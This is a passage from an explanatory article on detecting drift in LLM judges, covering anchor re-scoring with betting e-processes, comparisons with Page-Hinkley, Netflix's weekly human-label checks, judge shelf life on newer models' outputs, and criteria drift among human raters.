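| What changed | Anchor supply | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "product" | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
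| Nothing | Larger | 2 | 0 | 58 |
| Nothing | Smaller | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Product | Larger | 2 | 41 | 17 |
| Product | Smaller | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Judge | Larger | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge | Smaller | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Both | Larger | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Smaller | 10 | 50 | 0 |

With too few anchor scores, the system still detected all 60 changes in the judge but attributed 48 of them to the product. Each of these errors could lead a company to search for a product fault that didn't exist. On TL;DR, the system attributed 5 of 60 judge changes to the product when it had the larger supply of anchor scores, and 58 when it had the smaller supply.

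The delays explain the difference. Half of the anchor alarms came within about 120 outputs of the change at the faster rate and 420 at the slower one, or 24 and 21 anchor scores respectively. This fits the formula, since a drop of 0.25 is 0.125 after rescaling, and with λ = 2 and no noise the money reaches 100 after 21 scores. Each anchor gave about the same evidence in both set-ups, but at the slower rate the evidence came too late.

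Li proves that a product fault leads to the verdict "judge" with a probability of at most α, which was 0.1 in these tests. There is no such limit on the opposite mistake, blaming the product for a change in the judge. Li nevertheless claims in the conclusion that the system is guaranteed not to make this mistake more often than α, although it did so in 48 of 60 verdicts.

### Waiting longer, or re-scoring at once

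The stricter prompt is a harder test than the synthetic change on HelpSteer2 because it causes a smaller shift, which takes longer to detect with the anchors. Li tried three guard windows, with 200 anchors and one anchor score per five outputs. The table shows how often the system reported a product fault in 120 streams where the judge had changed. Half of these streams also had a product fault.

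| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 | 5 |
| 150 outputs | 18 | 1 |
| 300 outputs | 10 | 0 |

The shift was larger on TL;DR, so the anchors detected it first more often. Li's text reports 240 correct verdicts out of 240 for the longest window on TL;DR, but the published table contains only 120 such streams.

Widening the window delayed the verdict "product" but did not change how many product faults the system found or how often it wrongly identified the judge as the cause. For a chatbot that gives 100 answers a day, a window of 300 means that a team whose product has a real fault waits three more days before looking for the cause.

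The wait comes from Li's steady schedule. A window of 300 outputs contains 60 anchor scores, which the judge could produce within minutes of a product alarm. Re-scoring in a burst after each alarm would avoid the delay and use the same number of anchor scores. The betting process allows this because its guarantee holds whenever the team decides to look and however many scores it collects. The team would still have to draw anchors at random from the whole set, since picking those most likely to show a change would make the game unfair.

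The misattribution rates are rough. In a separate comparison of set-ups with 30 streams each, Li reports that the system wrongly attributed 33% of stricter-prompt changes to the product on HelpSteer2 with a window of 50, compared with 29 of 120 (24%) in the table. Li also found that the rate fell to 3% with the least sensitive product monitor, so the choice of monitor matters far more than this discrepancy.

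### How many anchors a small change requires

The more lenient judge was the hardest to detect. The share of streams in which the system noticed it depended heavily on the supply of anchors:

| Anchors | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50, one per 20 outputs | 7% | 7% |
| 150, one per 8 outputs | 62% | 38% |
| 200, one per 5 outputs | 100% | 83% |

The figures in the first row are low mostly because the streams ended too soon after the change. Each had 900 outputs left, enough for only 45 anchor scores at the slowest rate. A shift of 0.07 is 0.035 after rescaling, and even with λ = 2 and no noise, 45 scores would multiply the gambler's money by only about 21, short of the threshold of 100. In a longer stream, the same anchors would have detected the change more often.

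Li changed the number of anchors and the rate of re-scoring together, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The rate determines how fast evidence accumulates, while the number of anchors determines how closely the shift on the anchors matches the shift on similar items. Suppose the two judges' scores for an item differ with a standard deviation of 0.15 around an average shift of 0.07. With 50 anchors, the shift in the set will usually lie between 0.03 and 0.11, and with 200 anchors between 0.05 and 0.09. If the shift in the set happens to be only 0.03, the change will take a long time to detect even with more frequent re-scoring. More anchors don't help if they are unlike the product's everyday outputs, as happened with GPT-5.5 and the research proposals.

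The figure of 100% for HelpSteer2 also needs a small correction. In Li's comparison with other methods, the betting process detects 97% of the same changes (58 of 60). Li doesn't explain the difference, but the comparison probably excludes alarms raised before the judge changed. The rolling z-test's figures support this reading, since it detected 73% of the changes (44 of 60) and raised an alarm too early in the other 16 streams. If the betting process also raised an alarm too early in two streams, the verdict "judge" was correct there only by luck.

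### The comparison with Page-Hinkley

Page-Hinkley is a classical method for detecting a change in an average. It adds up each score's deviation from the running average, minus a small allowance, and sounds an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point. The right threshold depends on how noisy the scores are. Li set the threshold using 60 streams with no change, aiming for false alarms in 10% of them. The table shows the share of changes each method detected and, in brackets, the median delay in outputs.

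| | Betting process | Page-Hinkley |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, more lenient | 97% (498) | 8% (555) |
| HelpSteer2, stricter | 97% (370) | 65% (530) |
| HelpSteer2, synthetic | 97% (120) | 100% (295) |
| TL;DR, more lenient | 83% (555) | 40% (550) |
| TL;DR, stricter | 100% (205) | 100% (248) |
| TL;DR, synthetic | 100% (140) | 100% (165) |

Both methods kept false alarms below 10%. The betting process was much better at detecting the more lenient judge and was usually faster. Li claims the betting process was the fastest for every change, but on TL;DR, Page-Hinkley had a slightly shorter median delay for the more lenient judge. This is not a real advantage, because the median covers only the 40% of changes that Page-Hinkley detected.

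The large difference for small changes may partly reflect how Li set up Page-Hinkley. A large allowance makes the method insensitive to small shifts, and Li reports only one version of it. The stronger argument for betting is that it doesn't need unchanged streams to set a threshold. When Li used classical methods to monitor the product stream, their thresholds did not work reliably on new streams. Li set the thresholds for a false alarm rate of about 10%, but Page-Hinkley gave false alarms in 12% of new streams and Shiryaev-Roberts, a related method, in 27%.

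The betting process gave false alarms in only 3% of unchanged streams, partly because its threshold is designed for monitoring with no end date. A team that commits to an end date can sometimes use a lower threshold and detect changes sooner, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains. The team loses its guarantee on false alarms if it continues past that date.

### Changes that come late

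In Li's main set-up, the judge changed after 60 anchor scores, and in the set-ups with slower re-scoring it changed after even fewer. A real judge may stay the same for a year before changing, which could make the change much harder to detect. Li's system sets the size of each bet from past gaps. If it averages all of them, thousands of scores from before the change keep the average close to the baseline, and the bets stay tiny long afterwards.

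In a rough calculation with a rescaled shift of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the alarm takes about 200 more scores if the change comes after 60 anchor scores, as in the main set-up. If the change comes after 6,000, the alarm takes about 1,000 more. It may also take longer because the gambler has lost money on earlier bets. With 0.01 units left at the time of the change, the noise-free example with λ = 1 would take 189 scores instead of 95.

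Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every moment when the change might have occurred. In a simple version, the gambler's money is topped up to 1 whenever it has fallen below that:

Mₙ = eₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Past losses then no longer matter. But the top-ups make the game unfair, so even if the judge never changes, a false alarm will usually come eventually. The method guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least b anchor scores on average, where b is the threshold. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) adds that the chance of a false alarm within the first t scores is at most t/b.

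This protection requires a higher threshold. To keep the total risk at 10% over the 240 anchor scores in a stream of the main set-up, each of the ten gamblers would need a threshold of 24,000 instead of 100. Without noise and with λ = 1, the alarm would then take 207 scores instead of 95. Li's single process is the better choice over such a short period. A team that expects to use a judge for years needs the restarts more and can probably accept an occasional false alarm.

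Restarts can also be combined with Li's stricter guarantee. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) give each later start a smaller stake, so that the stakes never total more than 1. In their analysis, the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. The delay in detecting a change after 6,000 scores would therefore be only moderately longer than for a change after 60.

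### What the alarms leave open

The test with the more lenient judge provides little evidence about attribution. The product alarm responds only to falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them, so it can't cause a false product alarm. Li acknowledges this and treats the stricter prompt as the real test. But a lenient judge can hide a real fault by raising the scores of worse outputs. If the anchors then miss the change, as they did in 93% of streams with the smallest supply, the team may get no alarm.

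When both the product and the judge change, the system is designed to return the verdict "judge", because scores from a changed judge can't support a conclusion about the product. The perfect result for simultaneous changes on HelpSteer2 therefore shows only that the system detected the change in the judge. The team can use the two-way split to find out whether the product also became worse.

Li's lenient change also only simulates a silent update. Li deliberately replaced the Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is from a different and smaller line of models. The 60 streams for each condition reuse the same stored scores and the same replacement, so 60 correct verdicts are good evidence about that replacement but not about 60 different updates. The second dataset helps, but it involves the same two models.

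The monitor also tracks only averages. On correctness in HelpSteer2, the new judge's average score differed from the old one's by less than 0.01, yet it gave 30% of the answers a different score. If a judge starts to rank items differently but its averages stay the same, the anchor alarm won't detect it. A team could add a gambler who bets on the absolute difference between each anchor's new and old scores, with the judge's noise floor as the baseline.

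Averages can also hide a change that affects only one topic. If a judge becomes stricter only on answers about programming, the anchors on other topics dilute the shift. Li pools the anchors across topics because splitting 200 among six topics would leave about 33 for each, and running more tests would raise the threshold.

Another problem is random variation in the judge. Li's simulated judge gives an anchor the same stored score every time, so the baseline is exact. Real judges vary, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* showed with repeated runs. If a team scores 200 anchors once and the random part of a score has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average gap will be off by about 0.007, which is an error of about 0.0035 in the rescaled baseline. That error is harmless over a few hundred anchor scores, but in the long run the gambler can win money from even a tiny error and cause a false alarm.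 Scoring the anchors several times at the start makes the error smaller. The team can also ignore shifts below, say, 0.02 by lowering the rescaled baseline by 0.01 for the bet on strictness and raising it by 0.01 for the bet on leniency.

Finally, Li's assumption that the human labels remain valid hardly matters for detecting a change in the judge, because the labels cancel out:

(new score − label) − (old score − label) = new score − old score

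An outdated label therefore can't set off the alarm, but it can mislead a team about whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one. One solution is to keep collecting new labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people label about 300 new items every week.

Because the labels cancel out, a team without labels could still run the alarm on the old scores alone. It might even detect changes sooner, because the gap between judge and human varies a lot from anchor to anchor, and this variation is noise for the gambler. Comparing each anchor's new score with its own old score removes this noise.

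### Cost and timing

Li estimates that a call to the strong judge costs $0.00156 and a call to the cheap one an eighth of that. The main set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that, the sample of new outputs for about 30, and the anchors for 20. For a million outputs, the total is about $1,000 instead of $1,560, including about $310 for anchors. A team that already uses its strong judge on everything would pay 20% more to add anchors.

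Li also describes a cheaper set-up that costs 21%. It scores few new outputs with the strong judge and re-scores one anchor per 20 outputs. But it missed 95% of the product faults in Li's main test, and detecting such faults is the monitor's main purpose. The main set-up also missed some faults. On HelpSteer2, its detection rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the topic and rubric, and it was close to zero for verbosity, where the cheap judge's scores were a poor guide to the strong judge's.

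A rate of one anchor in five isn't right for every product. At 50 outputs a day, the 95 scores in the worked example would take more than nine days, but the team could re-score 95 anchors every day for about 15 cents. At a million outputs a day, the 95 scores would take less than a minute, and a much lower rate would be enough if the strong judge also scored a smaller share of the new outputs. Attribution depends on how fast the anchor evidence grows compared with the evidence in the product stream.

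A team can spend less by testing only whether the model behind the judge has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends a model a single token, a word or part of a word, and records the probabilities the model assigns to the next one. In its experiments, this detected changes as small as one step of further training. But many providers don't reveal these probabilities. On the gateway OpenRouter, only 23% of the reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops tests for users who can see only a model's answers.

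These checks can't replace the anchors. They use their own inputs, so they would miss a colleague's edit to the judge's prompt, and they can flag a change in the model that doesn't affect its scoring. But a team could run one every hour and re-score the whole anchor set as soon as it flags a change, while also re-scoring the set on a slower regular schedule to catch what the check can't detect.

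## A judge in production, and what old items cannot reveal

If a judge gives its anchors the same scores as before, Li's monitor raises no alarm. The judge may still be wrong about the product's newest outputs, which can be quite unlike the anchors. To find out, a team needs new items with new human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, an August 2026 paper by researchers at Netflix, describes a system that collects them every week.

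### The weekly sample

Netflix's system writes short texts that explain a recommendation, for example by comparing a film with one the member has already watched. During the tests it produced hundreds of thousands of different explanations a week, too many for people to check, so a language model judges each one against three pass/fail criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential. If an explanation fails, the system sends the judge's reason back to the model that wrote the explanation, which has up to three more attempts. The system drops explanations that still fail. More than 75% eventually pass.

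Each week the team draws about 300 explanations. At least three people rate each one, and the majority decides its label. The sample contains fixed shares of explanations that passed at once, passed after revision, or never passed and were dropped. It also favours newly added titles, where the team expects problems to appear first. Without the dropped explanations, nobody would notice if the judge began to reject good work.

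The fixed shares make one week comparable with the next, but they also affect the results, as the choice of old answers did in the school tests. Suppose the judge passes 7,500 of 10,000 explanations, including 150 bad ones, and drops 2,500, including 1,350 bad ones. It has caught 90% of the 1,500 bad explanations. A sample of 150 passed and 150 dropped explanations would contain about 3 and 81 bad ones, so the judge would appear to catch 96%. It would also appear to pass only 68% of the good explanations, when the true figure is 86%. The paper doesn't state the shares or indicate that the team corrects for them. Without a correction, the weekly figures can show that the judge has changed but not how many bad explanations reach members.

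### Human disagreement as the yardstick

The team computes three figures from the sample: the share of bad explanations the judge rejects, the share of good ones it passes, and the share of bad ones it rejects for the same reason as the human raters. Another language model compares the reasons, and in a test on 300 pairs its verdicts matched those of trained raters 98.6% of the time.

The team also computes each figure for every rater, using the same majority labels. The judge passes the check if

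M(judge) ≥ mean of M(raters) − 2 × standard deviation of M(raters)

M is any of the three figures. Suppose three raters reject 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations. The mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must reject at least 80%. The team applies the rule to the whole sample and again to the newly added titles.

The rule has no fixed threshold because some weeks are harder than others. If people disagree more about a difficult sample, the judge gets more leeway, which can become very large. If the three raters reject 95%, 80% and 65% of the bad explanations, a judge that rejects only half of them still passes. With so few raters, one careless person is enough to cause this. A team could prevent it by adding a fixed minimum.

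The rule also puts the judge at a disadvantage because each rater helps decide the majority label and the judge doesn't. If three raters and a judge are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, a rater agrees with the majority in 91% of cases and the judge in only 88%. The team could avoid this by comparing each rater with a majority that leaves that rater out, but it would need more raters to break ties.

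The human labels also help show whether the model that writes the explanations or the judge has changed. When the share of explanations that pass at the first attempt falls and stays low, the researchers interpret this as a fault in the model, but a judge that had become stricter would cause the same fall. If the raters also reject more first attempts than before, the writing has probably become worse; otherwise, the judge is the more likely cause.

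### Five weeks without an alert

When the judge fails the check, a language model reads the cases the judge got wrong, including those it rejected for the wrong reason, and rewrites the rubric. The procedure tries several rewrites and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of labelled explanations. Rejecting bad explanations counts three times as much as each of the other two figures, because a bad explanation that gets through can damage members' trust, while a rejected good one can be revised. A person reviews the new rubric before the team uses it, and the team keeps the old one in case it has to go back.

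If a change in the underlying model caused the alert, restoring the old rubric won't restore the old judge, because the rubric will now run on the new model.

Netflix tested the explanations for five weeks with tens of millions of members. The judge stayed within the limits in every weekly sample, including on new titles, so no alert triggered retuning. This is good evidence against a large loss of agreement during those weeks. A smaller loss would be hard to detect. If 60 of the 300 explanations are bad and the judge normally rejects 90% of them, the weekly estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

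The result doesn't show that the alarm works. If an alarm never sounds, there may have been nothing to detect, or it may be too insensitive. The researchers acknowledge that they have tested retuning only offline and can't say how the system would handle a year of changes. A team could test the alarm by running a deliberately weakened judge, such as one with the original rubric, on the stored samples and checking whether the rule raises an alert.

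The members who saw explanations also watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them. But the comparison group saw no explanations, so this result is about the explanations, not the judge that screened them.

### A fixed judge on answers from newer models

Fresh labels are needed because a judge can become less accurate without changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues tested this with judges they had trained.

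Each item was a question with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The main test used competition maths problems. The older models that wrote the answers solved 17% to 26% of these problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

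The researchers trained three judges on answers from older models and separate copies on answers from newer ones. They used three training methods: imitating good verdicts, learning to prefer good verdicts to bad ones, and a combination of the two. The table shows results for the combined method. Each cell gives the judge's accuracy on answers from older models, then its accuracy on answers from newer models. None of the questions had appeared in training.

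| Judge | Untrained | Trained on older models' answers | Trained on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8%, 27.8% | 58.5%, 55.3% | 57.6%, 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8%, 29.1% | 56.7%, 53.3% | 58.8%, 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8%, 38.0% | 71.4%, 65.2% | 68.5%, 71.1% |

Mistral shows the problem most clearly. The judge trained on older answers was right 71.4% of the time on that kind of answer and 65.2% on newer ones. Its weights and prompt were the same in both tests, and its temperature was zero. Re-scoring the older answers would have produced nearly the same verdicts, so an anchor alarm would not have gone off even though the judge made more mistakes on newer ones.

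Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older answers perform poorly on newer ones. All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer answers, by an average of 3.6 points, but the untrained judges also did worse, by an average of 3.5. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the newer answers being harder to judge, perhaps because stronger models' mistakes are less obvious.

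Better evidence that the training data matter comes from comparing judges on the same answers. On newer answers, judges trained on newer material beat those trained on older material by 4.1 points on average. On older answers, they did 1.1 points worse. Training on newer answers therefore didn't simply produce a better judge overall. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for Ministral with the combined method. (The paper's text attributes it to Mistral with a different method, for which the published scores give 4.4.)

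The size of the effect depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, judges trained on older answers lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on newer ones. With about 2,500 pairs in each test, differences this small could be chance. The study also can't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its ability, because all the newer models were stronger than the older ones.

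New questions caused a larger fall in accuracy than new models. The Mistral judge trained on newer answers was right 81.3% of the time on new answers to questions from its training, and 71.1% of the time on new questions. Huang, Bu and colleagues similarly found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuned judges can beat GPT-4 on tests that resemble their training data but generalise less well. This matters for Netflix because it adds each weekly sample to the data for tuning and validation, so old samples can't serve as an independent test of a retuned judge.

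A team could also continue training its old judge on newer answers instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues' table of scores doesn't support their claim that this almost removed the advantage of a fresh start for two of the three judges. On newer answers, a fresh start with the method they used for this test gained 7.0 points for Llama, 4.4 for Mistral and 4.3 for Ministral. Continued training gained 3.3, 0.7 and 0 points. For Mistral and Ministral, the gap between accuracy on older and newer answers did shrink, but mainly because both judges became less accurate on the older ones. A team that retrains a judge should therefore check its accuracy on older and newer answers separately, not just the gap between them.

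### The code checker that rejected working code

A conventional program can fail on new material too. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, each version attempted 50 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode, whose automatic checker accepted an answer only if it was valid Python and passed the site's tests.

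| Accepted answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, as delivered | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

The June versions had begun to put three backticks before and after their code. Many chat programs use these marks to display code neatly, but Python can't run them. After the researchers removed everything except the code, GPT-4's result rose from 26 to 35 of 50 problems instead of falling. A rise of that size could still be chance, but nothing suggests that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

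Running the same checker on the March answers again would still give 52%, so in the two-way split the verifier part is zero and the material part is −42 points. This is correct, because the answers had changed. But the material part only measures the change as this checker scores it, and the checker gave answers with formatting marks the same result as answers with a programming error.

The first version of the paper didn't include results with the extra text removed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (July 2023), Narayanan and Kapoor criticised it for not testing whether the code itself was correct. They distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt, and found no evidence that GPT-4's capability had declined. The revised paper added the missing results but still treats the formatting as a fault, because the prompt had asked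 for code only. That is also reasonable, since software that runs the model's answers directly would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes in behaviour make it hard to build reliable products.

Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar problem in a test that asked whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got everything right. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The supposed loss of mathematical ability was mostly a change in which answer the model usually gave.

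The revised paper tested GPT-4 on equal numbers of primes and composites, and its accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. But the paper's composites included many easy ones, such as even numbers, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30. This probably explains part of the disagreement. The March version could recognise an even number as composite, so its score depended heavily on which composites the test contained.

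### When people change their minds about what is good

New human labels can expose these failures, but people's standards also change. The rater drift in examinations was a change in how strictly people applied a fixed rubric. People can also change the rubric itself as they see new cases.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine developers with experience of language-model products. The developers used a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs and writes automatic checks for those criteria. In the main task, a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets, and the developers marked its outputs as good or bad.

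Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had at first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. Another developer became unsure whether a name from a hashtag was acceptable without the hash sign. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading.

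One developer twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent labels therefore do not always mean that the standard is stable, and a judge tuned on them may learn a rule its users no longer believe in.

The study was small, and the developers had little time and no agreed rubric. Trained raters with written guidelines should change their criteria less. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would keep the criteria from changing, because the criteria depended on the outputs people saw. A new model can make a kind of mistake that nobody anticipated when the criteria were written.

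Netflix's weekly reviews found problems that the agreement figures did not capture. Some explanations compared two stand-up comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met all three criteria but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and retune the judge to match. Raters and judge then change together, so their agreement may stay high even if the share of explanations that pass changes considerably. Each label therefore needs a record of the guidelines used to assign it, just as each score needs a record of the verifier that produced it.

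### Separating the three causes

When the gap between ETS's unchanged engine and its human raters grew, there were two possible causes to separate. If the judge can change as well, there is a third. With V for the judge's average score and H for the raters', the growth of the gap, [V₁(new) − H₁(new)] − [V₀(old) − H₀(old)], is the sum of three parts:

- the change in the judge, V₁(old) − V₀(old)
- the change in the raters' standard, H₀(old) − H₁(old)
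- the effect of the new material, [V₁(new) − H₁(new)] − [V₁(old) − H₁(old)]

Suppose the chatbot team's judge and its raters each passed 80% of the answers in March. In April the judge passes 88% of the new answers and the raters pass 78%, a gap of 10 points. The team then has both assess the March answers again. The judge still passes 80% of them, but the raters now pass only 76%. The change in the raters therefore accounts for 80 − 76 = 4 points of the gap, the judge accounts for none, and the new material accounts for the remaining (88 − 78) − (80 − 76) = 6 points. With only the labels for the new answers, the team might have blamed the whole gap on an update to the judge.

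| Check | Change in the judge | Change in the human standard | Judge less accurate on new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge re-scores old items | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| People relabel old items | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| People label new items | Shows a gap, but not the cause | Shows a gap, but not the cause | Shows a gap, but not the cause |

Having the judge re-score old items takes the least work, since it needs no new human ratings. Relabelling old items does need them, but a team that already labels new items every week can add it easily. If three raters label each of 300 new items, the team collects 900 ratings a week, and relabelling 50 old items the same way would add 150.

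As in trend scoring, the team should draw the old items at random and not tell the raters which ones they are. Items from several months ago are better than last week's, because raters are less likely to remember them. Fifty items are too few to detect a small change in a single week, but if the guidelines stay the same, the team can combine ten weeks of results and compare 500 old labels with 500 new ones.
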